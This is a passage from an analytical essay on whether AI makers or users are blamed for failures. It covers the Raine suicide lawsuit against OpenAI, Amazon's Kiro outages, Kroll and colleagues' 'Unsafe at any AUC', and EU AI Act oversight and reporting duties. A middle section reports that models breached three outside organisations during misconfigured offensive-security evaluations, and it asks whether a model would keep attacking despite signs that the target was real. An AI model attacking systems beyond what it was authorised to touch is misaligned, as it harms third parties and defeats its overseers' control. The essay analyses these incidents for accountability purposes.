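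OpenAI responded in court that November. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI attributing the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said he had broken rules that required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures.

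The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

A defendant's first answer usually includes every defence its lawyers might later need, so the list of misuses is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's engineers believe than a technical report would be. Even so, the claim that the use was unforeseeable is implausible, because OpenAI had a rule against using its product for self-harm.

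The 100 referrals are evidence in OpenAI's favour, because they show that the chatbot repeatedly pointed him towards help. They are also evidence that the system had detected danger and let the conversations continue. The lawsuit is about the chatbot's other replies, which the figure does not describe. His earlier history does not rule out a fault in the product either. A faulty product can harm a vulnerable person and leave most others unhurt, just as an M16 with a pitted chamber might work until it got dirty.

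Under OpenAI's terms, users also agreed to limit their reliance on ChatGPT's output. Such a clause may be reasonable for an accountant checking a sum, but a boy in a suicidal crisis could not be expected to act as the safety check on the system he was confiding in.

The evidence is much better than what the Navy had in 1942, because the conversations survive. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint had quoted the conversations selectively, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not how much its replies affected what he did.

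OpenAI has changed its product more than its explanation of the cause. After the lawsuit, it announced controls that let parents limit teenagers' use and receive alerts about possible distress. No verdict appears to be close. A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among the lawsuits to be handled together, and in August the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

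Blaming the user is more plausible in some of the other cases. Hindustan Times reports that the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University has filed a suit alleging that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's conversations. If the accused man is guilty, he deserves the blame for the killings, but a court could still find that the chatbot should have detected the danger.

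### Models that entered outside companies' systems

In some evaluations, testers ask an AI model to attack practice targets in a closed environment to learn how dangerous the model could be. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations of this kind. Meta blamed a partner's misconfiguration for the same kind of incident that summer.

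A bad configuration can explain how a model could reach a real company. It may also explain why the model attacked, if the test presented the real system as another practice target. The model would then have done what the testers asked, and its error would resemble that of a pilot who pulled the wrong lever because two levers felt the same.

Configuration does not show whether the model had signs that the target was real and carried on regardless. It also does not show whether a clear instruction to stay within bounds would have stopped it. Testers could find out safely with simulated companies, by varying how real the target looks and how plainly the instructions forbid attacking it. A model that stops when the signs are clear probably needs little more than a better test environment, but one that keeps going has a fault that network settings cannot correct.

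Fixing only the configuration could hide such a fault, because a properly closed test contains no real company for the model to attack. The behaviour might then go unnoticed until somebody gave the model access to real systems for ordinary work. Similarly, the Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep, which hid the faults in its exploder until crews corrected the depth.

In its account, Anthropic blamed its own test arrangements rather than users. Meta's account comes closer to blaming users, though a partner firm has its own records and lawyers and can defend itself far better than a rifleman could.

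### Why users might take the blame

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that AI companies are repeating the mistakes behind earlier disasters. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on carmakers who blamed crashes on reckless drivers. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance. Kroll and colleagues argue that a good score for a component does not make the system around it safe.

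Kroll and colleagues include "kick the can" among their six "unlearned lessons". Designers leave difficult decisions to operators or users, then blame bad outcomes on misuse. Early factory owners and machine designers likewise blamed workers for injuries. Engineers eventually adopted safeguards that a worker had to engage before the machine would run, and Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 description of the principle.

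The argument that the same thing is now happening with AI has four premises. Kroll and colleagues support the last two most directly.

AI systems often fail intermittently. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a fault appears once in 200 attempts, an investigator who repeats a user's request ten times has a (1 − 1/200)¹⁰ chance, or about 95 per cent, of seeing nothing wrong, and may conclude that the user did something different. The investigator would need about 600 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

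The maker also holds most of the records. A user may have a copy of the conversation, but the company knows which version of the model answered, what hidden instructions it had and whether a safety filter intervened. In Amazon's case, the public learned of a change to an internal document only because a newspaper obtained both versions.

Terms of use and workplace rules make the user responsible for checking an AI's output. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. The hospital blames the nurse, whose job now includes catching such errors, though the tool may not give her the information she needs to do so.

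Finally, companies release AI products in a hurry. Kroll and colleagues describe a "permanent rush culture" in which managers make up for delays by cutting safety margins. They cite the submarine USS Scorpion, lost after the US Navy shortened its overhaul to return it to service sooner. In AI, they point to rapid product cycles and to companies releasing test versions as finished infrastructure. The internal note about Amazon's incomplete safeguards fits this description.

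A rushed release supports the conclusion less directly than the other premises do, because rushing tends to increase real user errors as well as defects, as it did with the M16.

The four premises show that companies have the motive and the opportunity to blame users wrongly, but not that they often do. Kroll and colleagues don't name a real hospital where a nurse was blamed for a chatbot's failure. Their main AI example is the Uber crash in Tempe. They treat the safety driver as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but don't mention that federal investigators found she had been distracted by her phone. Most of their other cases are famous disasters, which aren't evidence of how often users are wrongly blamed.

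### Why AI faults may be easier to diagnose

A torpedo that missed its target sank, whereas a company can keep an exact copy of an AI model and run it again. Making 600 attempts would be tedious for a person, but a computer might do it in an afternoon. If the fault appears in three of them, nobody can blame it entirely on the user who first reported it.

A replay works only if the company has kept the same version of the model, along with its instructions and the information it could access. Amazon rightly updated its internal guidance after the outage in March, but an engineer who asked the tool the same question today might get good advice and doubt that there had been a problem.

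AI products also have far more users than the Navy had submarines. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a million similar conversations will contain about 100 examples. Pooling reports from many users can reveal a shared defect that nobody would infer from a single report, as with the four torpedo crews in the earlier calculation. But somebody has to collect the reports, and lawsuits are a poor way to do it because lawyers choose clients who have suffered serious harm. The suits against OpenAI can show that similar complaints recur, but they can't show how often ChatGPT helped people in the same state of mind.

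Outsiders can test many of these products without the maker's permission. Anyone with an account can repeat a question to a public chatbot, whereas a submarine captain could not buy a torpedo and fire it through a net to test it. Outside testing is much less useful for a tool like the one at Amazon, which drew on internal documents, or for a model that its maker has since withdrawn.

Companies also publish some of their failures. Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models. Amazon insisted that user error was to blame, but it also named the misconfigured role and the outdated wiki. The company says it has reviewed its mistakes for more than two decades through a process called Correction of Error.

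Kroll and colleagues praise site reliability engineering, the discipline large technology companies use to keep their services running. Its practitioners write a report after each serious failure and look for causes in the system instead of someone to blame. They also set an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service is allowed. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes, its engineers can delay new features until it is more reliable.

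This shows that software companies can diagnose failures well when they want to. But an outage costs the company money, so the company and its customers largely share the same interests. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the user may suffer nearly all the harm. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

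Some of that pressure comes from the press. A submarine captain in 1942 had no newspaper to take his side, but when Amazon blamed its engineers, journalists contradicted it almost at once. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times report had been the top story on a popular technology news site for seven hours before Amazon published its rebuttal.

The experiments on shared blame partly support both sides. When the human driver and the machine both erred, people blamed the human more, but only slightly more in the largest sample.

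### When people blame the AI for an organisation's failure

Journalists can also blame AI too quickly. If Amazon is right that AI wrote none of the code involved in its March outages, early reports blamed AI for ordinary engineering faults. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes Kiro's autonomous actions as central to at least two outages, including the second one that Amazon denies. But an AI system wrote the summary, apparently from press coverage, so it is not independent evidence against Amazon.

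The outdated wiki is a better example, because part of that failure would have existed without any AI. Amazon had left wrong instructions where its staff could find them, and a new engineer who read them might have made the same mistake. A better model might have noticed that the page was old. But a company that blamed only the model could replace the model and leave the page uncorrected for the next person or AI to read.

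Kroll and colleagues describe a more serious case. A healthcare model was supposed to find patients who needed extra care, but its developers had it predict how much each patient would cost. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. It may have predicted costs very well, so a more accurate version would have repeated the error. The fault lay in the developers' choice to predict costs, and calling it an AI failure could hide that choice.

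Blaming the AI can suit everybody inside an organisation, because nobody loses a job. If another company made the model, the manager who deployed it without a trial can also claim to be its victim. An investigator should therefore ask for the same kind of evidence when an organisation blames a tool it bought as when a maker blames the user.

### Learning from failures

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society much as electricity and the internet did. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations take time to learn how to use a new technology. Societies can therefore adapt to many of the risks as they appear, so they favour policies that build resilience over drastic restrictions based on uncertain predictions.

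There is some evidence that people use AI for fewer tasks than it could do. Roytburg cites Anthropic research, published by March 2026, which estimated that AI could in theory handle 94 per cent of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33 per cent.

But slow adoption is only useful if organisations use the time to learn the right lessons. A hospital that wrongly blames a nurse for a chatbot's error will retrain the nurse and buy more copies of the chatbot. If it wrongly blames the chatbot, it may give up a tool that was preventing more errors than it caused.

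Wrongly blaming users can also delay a repair that the maker would willingly make. Suppose a company investigates a fault once ten failures have been attributed to the product. If its support staff wrongly attribute 80 per cent of failures to users, the company will not start investigating until there have been 50 failures. At five failures a week, that would take ten weeks instead of two.

AI products also change faster than weapons did. The Navy needed 21 months to correct the Mark 14 torpedo's last major defect, but it was still using the torpedo by then. An AI company may replace a model several times in that period. Investigators might not find a fault until the model is out of use, while its successor has the same fault in a slightly different form. It would help to keep old versions available to investigators and to compare failures across successive models.

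This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since institutions did eventually learn from the torpedo, the welded ships and the M16. But their argument depends on investigators who can obtain the records and have no strong stake in the answer. Kroll and colleagues point to aviation and medicine, where reporting schemes protect people who disclose hazards. Fitts and Jones used anonymity for much the same reason when they asked pilots about their errors.

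### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many that employers use for hiring and some that control medical devices.

Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A company therefore could not meet its duty simply by naming an employee as the person responsible.

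The system must record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The provider must report the incident to the national authority once it has found a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

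That last rule would protect the evidence investigators need to replay a failure. The reporting rule is weaker because the provider is the first to judge whether its system caused the harm. A provider that sincerely thinks the user was at fault may decide it has nothing to report, even though the Act also covers harm that a system causes indirectly. The deployer's separate duty is a partial check on this.

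The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to report incidents involving these systems will have little practical effect before those dates.

A coding tool or a general chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so these rules would probably not have covered Amazon's outages or Adam Raine's conversations even if both had happened in Europe. Since August 2025, a separate rule has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this rule a year later. It could cover a death like Raine's in an EU country if the chatbot's model had contributed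 to it.
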